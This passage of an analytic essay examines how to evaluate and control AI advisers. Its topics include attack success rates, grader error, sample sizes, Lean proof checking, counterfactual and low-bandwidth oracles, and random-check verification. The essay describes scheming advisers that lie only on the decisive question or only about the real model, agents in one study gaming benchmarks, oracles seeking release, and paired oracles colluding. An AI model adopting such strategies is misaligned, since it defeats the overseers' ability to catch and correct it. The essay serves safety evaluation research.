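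Suppose a developer asks an AI adviser whether the next model is safe to release. If the answer is wrongly "yes", the developer may find out only after the release. Testers can instead ask the adviser about safer substitutes, such as small models, some of which they have trained to misbehave. They know which ones are faulty, so they can count how often the adviser approves one of them.

However, the small models may differ from the real one in the respect that makes it dangerous. A scheming adviser could also tell the truth about all the small models and lie only about the real one.

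Scientists normally correct bad judgements by trial and error. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that trial and error requires the mistakes to be tolerable, and releasing a dangerous AI may not be a tolerable mistake.

### Research that can correct itself

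Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about how well people can evaluate AI research. He distinguishes three kinds of work. In "number go up" research, people ask whether a measurement improved. In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, they ask whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the future, they can do little more than think about it.

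Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of judging normal science because they can correct their ideas through experiments and check mathematical arguments reliably. Much AI safety research can also rely on experiments, mathematics or both. AI systems doing this research could therefore do an enormous amount of testable work first, and some of that work could go into better ways of evaluating conceptual research. At this stage, the AI systems also need only match the best human experts, whose work other experts already have practice in judging.

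*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how well defined a research question can become when ideas are quick to test. The researchers asked AI agents to find ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small models. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on several benchmarks, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers and scored those the same way.

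"What should we try next?" is essentially the question that the foundation asks its model. Here the grader could answer it by trying everything. For all seven faults on which people submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human idea. (The comparison favours the AI, because the people had no chance to revise their ideas and the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.)

But an adviser can also optimize for the score instead of the goal. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted a method unchanged so that random variation might raise its score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark.

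Carlsmith largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that people can grade work that gets fast, safe feedback. They disagree more about how much important research is like that. Carlsmith's optimism also starts from the assumption that the models are not scheming, which limits its use in a control evaluation more than this disagreement does. Carlsmith notes that a code review may catch all of an employee's accidental bugs and still miss one the employee is trying to hide. Scientists have a good record of judging one another's work, but mostly work by colleagues who were trying to get it right, so testers can't assume that the record holds against an attacker.

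### Answers that a computer can check

Some answers are easier to grade than most code. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. About 45 percent came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will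 contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that nobody has yet verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Lean can check an answer that is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it the following day. This check is stronger than the one the bank has for its loan program, because Lean checks every step of the argument, while the hidden test covers only the loans that the grader thought to include.

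But Lean checks only the statement in the code, so somebody has to make sure it is the right one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem says no positive whole numbers satisfy a certain equation, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and three zeros satisfy it.

Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) concludes that a check can be sound and still fail to certify the claim that someone uses it to support.

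The written argument can also differ from the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and code versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and reports several mismatches. In one step, the written version controls a function using four more derivatives than the result needs, while the code uses five and so proves something weaker.

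Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not conclude that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. But Bastounis and colleagues give a simple case in which a chatbot was given a faulty proof of a true statement, asked to write it in Lean, and produced a correct proof instead. A grader who saw only that the code passed would wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

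When Lean checks the proof, an attacker would do better to tamper with the statement being proved. The grader therefore has to compare the statement in the code with the user's question. This is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but the statement of one recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups.

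Mathematics therefore suits control evaluations, but the results are a poor guide to other subjects. Lean makes the grader unusually reliable, and the judge too, because the judge can run the same check before accepting a proof. A programme officer has no such check for crop trials, so a low attack success rate on theorems would not mean that the foundation's grants were safe.

### Code that contains a judgement

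Some code is as hard to grade as advice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research tasks that seem clear-cut often involve many judgement calls. An AI agent that writes a program to test another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build situations that might provoke them, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. Poor decisions on any of these can make the experiment bad even if the program runs without errors.

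Suppose the foundation asks the model to write a program that analyses the seed trial. The program leaves out every plot without a final measurement, and many of those plots have none because the plants died. The surviving plants give an excellent average yield, so the foundation pays for another trial.

The red team may have planted this fault, but an honest analyst could have written the same line, since leaving out incomplete records is common and often reasonable. The grader has no list of correct outputs like the one for the loan program. The grader must decide how the analysis should treat the dead plants before calculating the right average. An agronomist reviewing a written recommendation would face the same question.

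The testers can get around this by inventing measurements in which they know the new seeds are no better than the old ones, then checking whether the program reports an improvement. But the program will pass unless the invented measurements include dead plants with missing records, so the testers have to think of the trick before they can catch it.

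## Turning test results into a measure of safety

The foundation wants to use the 6 percent from the crop test to decide whether the model is safe enough to consult, or whether a second specialist has made it safer. Either way, it treats the number as a measure of something beyond the test.

### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares attack success rates with survival rates in medical trials. If 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, doctors care about that number because it estimates how future patients will do. Nobody would accept comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI testers often make this kind of comparison because they calculate a success rate without saying what it is supposed to estimate.

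To define the probability that an attack on a randomly chosen question succeeds, testers have to fix the criteria for success, the distribution of questions the test draws on, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The observed success rate is a valid estimate of that probability only if the test questions represent the distribution and the grader applies the criteria correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues set out these requirements for tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, but they also apply to answers-only deployment.

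The criterion in the crop test is that the officer funds the trial with fewer useful findings. This criterion is precise, but it counts trivial successes, such as steering the officer from a trial with 21 findings to one with 20. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in another team's test of whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules for one of the ten requests in that category and clearly would not for two. The other seven were borderline, so a model that "failed" most of the ten was not necessarily unsafe.

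The distribution of questions should match the decisions the foundation will face, and the testers have to decide how much weight to give each decision. Suppose 90 percent of decisions are small grants, on which the attack works 2 percent of the time, and 10 percent are large grants, on which it works 40 percent of the time. If every decision counts equally, the attack success rate is 5.8 percent. If the testers weight decisions by money and large grants make up 80 percent of the budget, the rate is 32.4 percent.

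The conditions include how long officers have, whether they can question the model, and how many attempts the attacker gets. The number of attempts alone can turn a low success rate into a high one. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an 89 percent success rate for its own attack and 31 percent for a rival. The paper's attack was effectively scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival was scored on one. An attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

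The measured risk also depends on whether the unit is a single decision or a whole year. An attack that succeeds in 2 percent of decisions has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a year of 50 decisions.

### Compared with what?

Even a valid success rate doesn't measure how much harm an attack does, because the foundation's officers sometimes choose badly on their own. Suppose they make the right decision 80 percent of the time with an honest adviser, 60 percent with no adviser and 55 percent with an attacker.

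The attack lowers the result by 25 points compared with the honest adviser, but by only 5 points compared with no adviser. The foundation should use the 25-point figure if it has already decided to consult the model and wants to know how much it loses if the model is scheming. If it is still deciding whether to consult a model at all, it should use the 5-point figure, which measures how much worse off consulting one could leave it.

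The three numbers also give a break-even point of *p* = 0.8, where *p* is the probability that the model is attacking. Officers who consult the model are right 80 − 25*p* percent of the time, which beats the 60 percent they get right without it whenever *p* is below 0.8. If every decision matters equally, the foundation should therefore consult a model that is 79 percent likely to be attacking. But if a scheming model saves its attacks for the large grants, maximising the average number of right decisions is the wrong goal.

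The choice of baseline also determines which attacks the testers can detect. If an officer already prefers the seed trial, the attacker only needs to agree. A comparison with the officer deciding alone would show no loss, because the officer would have funded seeds anyway. The loss shows up only in a comparison with an honest adviser, who would have changed the officer's mind.

Researchers who study reliance on AI often ask people to decide before showing them any advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct initial decision after wrong advice, and notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the initial decision and the advice agree. Collecting initial decisions makes sense in a control evaluation too, because they distinguish officers whom the attacker misled from officers who were already wrong.

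*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with all three conditions. In it, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were paid for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the rest.

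| Condition | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| No partner | 70.2% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude's false arguments lowered participants' scores by 27.3 points compared with its true ones and by 15.1 points compared with working alone. The 82.4 percent score with true arguments is probably too low for an honest adviser, because Claude also lied to the same participants on other questions. They knew its advice might be unhelpful, and they followed it less as the quiz went on. Participants with a consistently honest adviser might have trusted it more and scored higher, which would widen the measured gap between true and false arguments.

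Honest mistakes seem to do less harm than this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. Its estimates imply that people did about 5.5 points better with advice than without it when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points worse when it was wrong. In most of these tasks the AI only gave its verdict, whereas Claude argued back, so the gap between 5 points and 15 may be due more to the conversation than to any intent to mislead. The comparison with unaided people on the same cases is important because questions an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. A tester who instead compared people's scores on those questions with their scores on all the others would mistake the effect of difficulty for an effect of the advice.

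### A score for how well lying pays

The benchmark from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues uses a measure that doesn't depend on how often the adviser lies. They call it the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is how strongly the judge believes the right answer after an adviser has argued for it, and p(false) is how strongly the judge believes the wrong answer after an adviser has argued for that. They come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' example, the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, which gives

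log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29

A positive score means that an adviser who wants to be believed does better by telling the truth. This helps developers choose a training method, because training rewards whatever the judge believes.

The measure also allows a comparison with a judge who hears no adviser. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues made this comparison on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2. The judge scored about 1.24 alone and between 1.37 and 1.42 when it heard a debate. When it could question a single adviser, it scored only 0.28 to 0.37, much worse than working alone. The experiment was small and the models are now old, so I don't expect these numbers to hold for current models.

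The score leaves out what the judge does next. A judge who believes the lying adviser with probability 0.6 will usually act on the lie, so the attack in the example above may work every time even though the score is positive. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 also give a score of 0.29, but a judge with those beliefs would act on neither answer. The score also measures the incentives of an adviser that wants agreement for its own sake. A scheming model that wants the seed trial funded gains nothing from being believed about the soil trial, however much more convincing the truth would be. For a control evaluation, p(false) and the level of belief at which the officer releases the money are more informative than the score.

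### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers are successful attacks. The grader catches 60 percent of them, but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other answers. In 1,000 answers, it flags 12 of the 20 successful attacks and 49 of the 980 other answers. The reported attack rate is therefore 6.1 percent, and about four in five flags are false alarms.

Suppose a new safeguard halves the number of successful attacks. The grader flags 6 of the remaining 10 and about 49.5 of the 990 harmless answers, so the reported rate falls only from 6.1 percent to about 5.6 percent. The 6.1 percent figure was a valid upper limit on the true rate, but the foundation could easily conclude from the small drop that the safeguard was a waste of money.

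If the testers know the grader's error rates, they can undo the damage. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the standard correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this is (0.061 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Testers who believe that rate is 4 percent would estimate a true rate of 3.8 percent, while those who believe it is 6 percent would estimate 0.2 percent. To estimate a 5 percent false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, they would need to check the grader on about 1,800 harmless answers.

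Chen, Lu and colleagues find that another method gives more precise estimates. Experts check a random sample of the answers, and the testers subtract the grader's average error. If the grader flags 30 answers in a sample of 500 and the experts find 10 successful attacks, the grader is overcounting by 4 percentage points, so an estimate of 6.1 percent becomes 2.1 percent. The sample has to represent the answers in the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a sample chosen for convenience will give the wrong correction if the grader makes more mistakes on the cases that count most.

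Comparisons are misleading when the grader makes different kinds of mistakes in the two conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80 percent of the answers from each system correctly. Because its mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the measured success rates are 60 and 46 percent.

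Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found this in practice. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then received different follow-up messages. An automatic grader counted how often they made unsupported claims. It agreed with a reference model on 92 percent of a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent depending on the message. In a separate sample scored with the automatic grader, a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge seemed to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. With the reference model's scores, the rise was 2.3 points and could have been zero. The reference was also a language model, so this shows that the graders disagreed but not which one was right. When Crayton tried the standard correction on another comparison, the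 estimate was 3.2 points, with a range from −14.6 to 19.7.

A control evaluation compares an attacking model with an honest one, and a grader is likely to treat them differently. An attacker writes to persuade, and a grader may mistake confident prose for good advice, or for an attack if it has learned to look for manipulation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with human labels on 6,642 responses from models under attack, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only responses that another automatic grader had already flagged, so the sample probably contained unusually many hard cases. The sample also can't show how many successful attacks that grader missed. The researchers left out the unflagged responses because most attacks fail, and checking the failures would have used up their budget.

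Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If the grader wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless answers, and the attacker gets 50 independent attempts and needs only one flag to succeed, a completely harmless model will appear to succeed 92 percent of the time.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose none of the attacks in a test succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of no successes in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent when *n* is 299. The testers therefore need 299 trials without a successful attack to rule out a 1 percent rate with 95 percent confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials, and ruling out 0.01 percent takes about 30,000.

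Clean results also become less informative as the rates get smaller. Suppose the testers want to know whether a safeguard has cut the success rate from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, and they run 520 trials without a single success. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this result is under the two rates, is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence for either rate. If the testers started out thinking the two rates were equally likely, they should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 44 percent, down from 50. Changing the odds by a factor of ten would take about 4,600 clean trials.

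All of this assumes that the grader catches every successful attack. If it catches only one in five, 299 trials without a flag rule out a success rate of about 5 percent or higher, rather than 1 percent. If nobody knows what share it catches, the trials can't rule out any rate, which is why *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate.

A developer can run 3,000 trials cheaply when the judge is a model, but human judges need time to think about each decision. At 20 minutes each, roughly what the freelancers in the earlier study of GPT-4's answers spent, 299 decisions take about 100 hours, 3,000 take 1,000 hours and 30,000 take 10,000 hours. The testers can't save time by giving one officer the same question twice, and they may run out of questions before reaching these totals, since each question needs a known answer. In Liu and colleagues'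 experiment, 888 people answered ten questions each, and the standard error on the loss caused by Claude's false arguments was still 2.6 points. An experiment of that size could barely have distinguished the 5-point loss in the foundation's example from no loss.

The experiments so far haven't needed so many trials, because advisers arguing for wrong answers often succeed a third of the time or more. A few dozen trials are enough to show that an ordinary reader is a poor safeguard. The number of trials becomes a problem only when a developer has much better safeguards and wants to claim that attacks almost never work.

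### Trials that are not independent

Ten decisions by one officer provide less information than one decision from each of ten officers, because an officer who is gullible in one decision is likely to be gullible in the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per officer and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 decisions by 30 officers are equivalent to about 158 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as approximate, but positive correlation clearly reduces the effective number of trials.

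This problem is more serious when trials share an attack policy. Suppose the red team writes one policy, which tells the model to exaggerate the seed team's experience, and runs it 299 times. The officers know the seed team well and are never fooled. The testers have shown that this policy works less than 1 percent of the time, but they have learned very little about a policy that conceals a flaw in the soil data, and another thousand runs of the first policy would not change that.

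Kaur makes a similar point about attackers who adapt. A hundred attempts by one expert, each based on what happened in the last, count as one trial. A second independent trial requires different people who share nothing with the first team. If ten such teams all fail, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 26 percent of similar teams would succeed. Few developers could afford ten skilled red teams, let alone 299.

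A single failure by a good red team can be strong evidence that a system is acceptable. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds 90 percent of the time against a dangerous system and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A passive test would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence when the dangerous rate is 0.1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 percent. But if the campaign would also succeed 85 percent of the time against an acceptable system, one failure reduces the odds by only a third.

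The testers can estimate the 90 percent by having the red team attack deliberately weakened safeguards, such as officers who approve recommendations without reading the supporting evidence. A team that can't beat those safeguards shouldn't be used to certify better ones. The 10 percent is harder to estimate because it requires safeguards that the testers already know to be acceptable. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and I know of no red team that has measured both for an answers-only system.

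### Many small harms and one decisive answer

The precision the foundation needs depends on how much damage a single bad answer can do. Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only a system's average behaviour over a long period matters. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before the developers can retrain it on what happened. The situation is low-stakes if ρ × *k*, the most damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake.

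Suppose the foundation makes 200 grants of £10,000 each year and reviews the model's advice after every 20. It can lose at most £200,000 between reviews, out of an annual budget of £2 million. If attacks succeed 2 percent of the time, it wastes about four grants a year, or £40,000. This average is all it needs, because it doesn't matter much which four grants go wrong. The foundation can decide whether the model is worth keeping by comparing £40,000 with the value of the model's good advice.

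This works only if the reviews find the bad grants. Christiano's argument begins by assuming that the developers can measure exactly how good each decision was, though he accepts that in reality they can't. If the reviewers can't recognise bad advice, *k* is effectively unlimited and the small losses continue for years. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which people understand. For an answers-only system that gives research advice, such gradual harm may be a more realistic danger than one spectacular lie.

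Now suppose the foundation also asks the model whether to put its whole £50 million endowment into one seed programme. Adding this question to the other 200 hardly changes the average success rate, but a scheming model would save its attack for this question. So the foundation needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed on this question alone.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst score instead of the average when rare failures could be catastrophic. That is the right quantity but hard to estimate. Suppose testers put 100 questions to five officers each, and attacks succeed 20 percent of the time on every question. There is still a 49 percent chance that at least four of the five officers will be fooled on at least one question, and the testers will report a worst case of 80 percent or more. They would have to retest the apparently weak questions with new officers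 to find out which are really weak.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) shows where such a number would fit in a complete argument for safety. It considers an AI that helps a developer with its research, including an oracle-only copy that suggests and prioritises research directions but can't run code. The argument relies on debate training rather than a control evaluation, but it also ends with an error rate. To establish safety, the developer must separately show that the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

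Buhl and colleagues find this plausible for their oracle because it can influence the world only by persuading people, its developers log and monitor the conversations, and the questions exclude value judgements. They also assume the oracle is not extremely superhuman. The claim is reasonable when the question is how to design one experiment among many, but not when it is whether to release the next model, because one wrong answer there might be enough to cause serious harm.

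For a decision like that, a developer might want the chance of a successful attack to be below 1 in 10,000. With human judges, showing this would take about 30,000 clean, independent trials on questions that are just as important, but there are not 30,000 such questions. For harms this rare, Kaur advises looking for a different kind of evidence instead of asking for larger tests.

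## Restrictions and checks that hold whatever the model's strategy

Some evidence about safety comes from how a system is built. A system that can return only "yes" or "no" cannot write a persuasive essay, however capable the model is and whatever its goals, so evaluators can establish this without running trials or having a red team guess at an attack policy. Few guarantees are this simple, and most of those that researchers have proposed depend on assumptions that someone still has to test.

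### Choosing from a list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted designs that would stay safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent, so they assumed the worst about its abilities. They assumed that at least one message it could write would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that can write anything will therefore write that message.

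Their low-bandwidth oracle can't write it, because it has to choose from a list. Suppose the operators list five companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names one, the operators act on the answer, and a week later they rank the companies by how well they did. The oracle then receives the reward

R = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company) / (number of companies − 1)

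Naming the best company earns 1, the second-best 0.75 and the worst 0. The episode then ends, and the next question starts afresh.

For less predictable questions, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter replies. The two 5-bit oracles can get around this limit, because their combined reply can be dangerous even if each half is safe. If the operators can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, neither oracle gains anything by cooperating. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle does best by supplying half of a message that gets them both released.

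A single oracle can cause the same trouble over time, even if it can answer only "yes" or "no". Any plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros, so an oracle could spell out a harmful plan if people kept asking whether the next bit was a 1. People are unlikely to do that by accident, but someone who wanted to misuse the oracle might do it on purpose. Ordinary questions can also add up, as the foundation's 40 yearly choices between soil and seed projects did. Those 40 choices have about 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers, too many for anyone to judge in advance.

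To prevent a harmful series of answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose making the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer, so that it has no reason to plan a series. This protection depends on the oracle's motivation, whereas the list limits each answer whatever the oracle wants.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can write answers of any length. Its safety comes from the timing of its reward. Suppose someone asks it to predict a company's profit:

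1. The oracle writes down its prediction.
2. A random draw determines whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually someone will. The operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down, and only then do they read the prediction.
4. Occasionally, perhaps 1 time in 100, the system hides the prediction from everyone. An automatic program waits for the actual profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

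The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system hides the prediction and 0 if people read it, F is the actual profit and o is the prediction. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score to an oracle that reports the profit it really expects. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this removes the incentive to manipulate. When people read the answer, it can affect the world, but the reward doesn't depend on what happens next. The reward depends on the outcome only when the system hides the answer, and a hidden answer can't affect the outcome, so the oracle can't increase its reward by changing the world.

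The company from the earlier example would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, but it would earn 10.5 if people read a prediction of 10.5. Under the counterfactual design, only hidden predictions are scored. The company earns 6 in those cases, so the self-fulfilling prediction of 10.5 scores −20.25 and a prediction of 6 scores 0.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on their 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on those that people read, because reading them changed the profits. The oracle correctly predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, which is useful for flood warnings but less useful to an investor.

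The design also limits which questions can be asked. The automatic program must be able to measure the outcome, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The research foundation would therefore sometimes have to fund a trial without seeing the advice. It also couldn't ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer was hidden, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

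Holtman proposes a version that avoids hiding real answers. The oracle predicts what would happen if people saw a blank screen instead of its answer, and shows that prediction to real people. But the system has to learn how people react to a blank screen without ever showing them one. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people received an answer to some other question, which told them as little about this one as a blank screen would.

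### Whether the model wants the reward

Both designs assume that the oracle maximises the reward its designers wrote down, but a scheming model pursues some other goal. If that goal is to get seed trials funded, a reward of zero for the answers people read doesn't discourage misleading answers. The model can give them even though the few that the system hides will get low scores.

The hidden answers would still be useful as random audits. The model can't tell in advance which answers the program will score, so on average 1 in 100 of its false predictions would produce evidence against it. This might expose a model that lies every day, but a model that lies only once, about the foundation's endowment, has a 99 percent chance of avoiding the audit. The list of permitted answers is more reliable, since even a scheming model can't give an answer outside the list, although it can choose the worst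 answer on it.

Training might not be able to guarantee that a model learns the goal its designers reward. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the AI could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Both produce the same answers in training and differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

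Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, any AI that gets the best possible score in all circumstances will imitate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest AI or an imitator, and no method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee the honest one. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce an imitator, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings.

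Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that a bad outcome is unlikely for one particular design. Their proposed system, a modern relative of the counterfactual oracle, estimates the probability that statements are true. It learns from a fixed set of data that separates established facts from things people have merely claimed, and nothing that happens after people use a prediction ever feeds back into that round of training. Training therefore has no direct reason to favour a predictor that steers events. The main result has the form

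probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training could start from were sorted by the size of their errors, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones at any level of error. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. If R were 1 in 10 million and C were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 100,000.

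Those two numbers are invented. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that the real ones are small, but they don't measure them. They say the harms they consider require many errors that fit together, or very large errors, and few predictors would make such errors by chance. One objection is that training might produce an internal process with its own goal. They reply that such a process would still have to cause the same rare pattern of errors, so the bound already covers it.

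This reply is more convincing for a long campaign of deception than for the foundation's problem, where one slightly wrong comparison between two trials is enough to misdirect a grant. The result also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The design is incomplete too, because the paper specifies what the step separating facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished method for it.

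### Checking parts of a claim at random

A guarantee can hold whatever the model's motives if it relies on what people check. In an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science, a powerful prover that may be lying tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks for details and accepts the claim only if it passes checks that a false claim would probably fail.

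*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this to a person reviewing a language model's answer. In its main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before talking to the model, the organiser lists all J requirements the schedule has to meet, such as that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker. The organiser then draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the organiser draws the speaker requirement and Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails whatever the model says.

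A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one requirement, so each random check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. The chance that it survives *n* checks is at most

(1 − 1/J)ⁿ

This formula doesn't include the model's strategy. The model can adapt to earlier questions and argue persuasively, but it can't change the schedule, the records or the organiser's next random draw. Acceptance depends only on passed checks, so the persuasive effect of conversation, which was large in the experiments with human judges, doesn't help the model.

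A conference with ten sessions has 100 requirements in Zhang and colleagues' version: one availability check for each session, and two checks for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. A schedule that breaks only one requirement has an 82 percent chance of passing 20 random checks, and getting that chance below 5 percent takes 299 checks. A control evaluation needs the same number of clean trials to rule out a 1 percent attack success rate, but those trials cover only the attacks that the red team tried, while the random checks cover every possible strategy.

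As Zhang and colleagues point out, the organiser would do better to go through the whole list once, since 100 correct checks settle the matter. Random checks are more useful when the list is too long to finish or when every false claim fails a large share of the possible checks. Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, is a good example. To verify a claimed product, a checker can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so it passes five independent checks at most 1 time in 32.

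### Mistakes and fatigue

Zhang and colleagues mainly add to the classical theory by allowing the verifier to make mistakes. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, a random check exposes a bad schedule with probability at least *c*/J. If *c* is 90 percent, the 100-requirement schedule needs 332 passed checks instead of 299.

Organisers may also want to check entries that look suspicious. The guarantee still holds if each check has a fixed chance of being random, but the formula doesn't include any benefit from targeting suspicious entries. If only one check in five is random, the number of checks needed rises to 1,663.

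Mistakes also make the organiser reject good schedules, because one failed check ends the review. Even if the model always supplies the right records, an organiser who is right 90 percent of the time has almost no guaranteed chance of getting a good schedule through 332 checks. To guarantee that good schedules pass at least 80 percent of the time, the organiser could make at most about one mistake in 1,300 checks.

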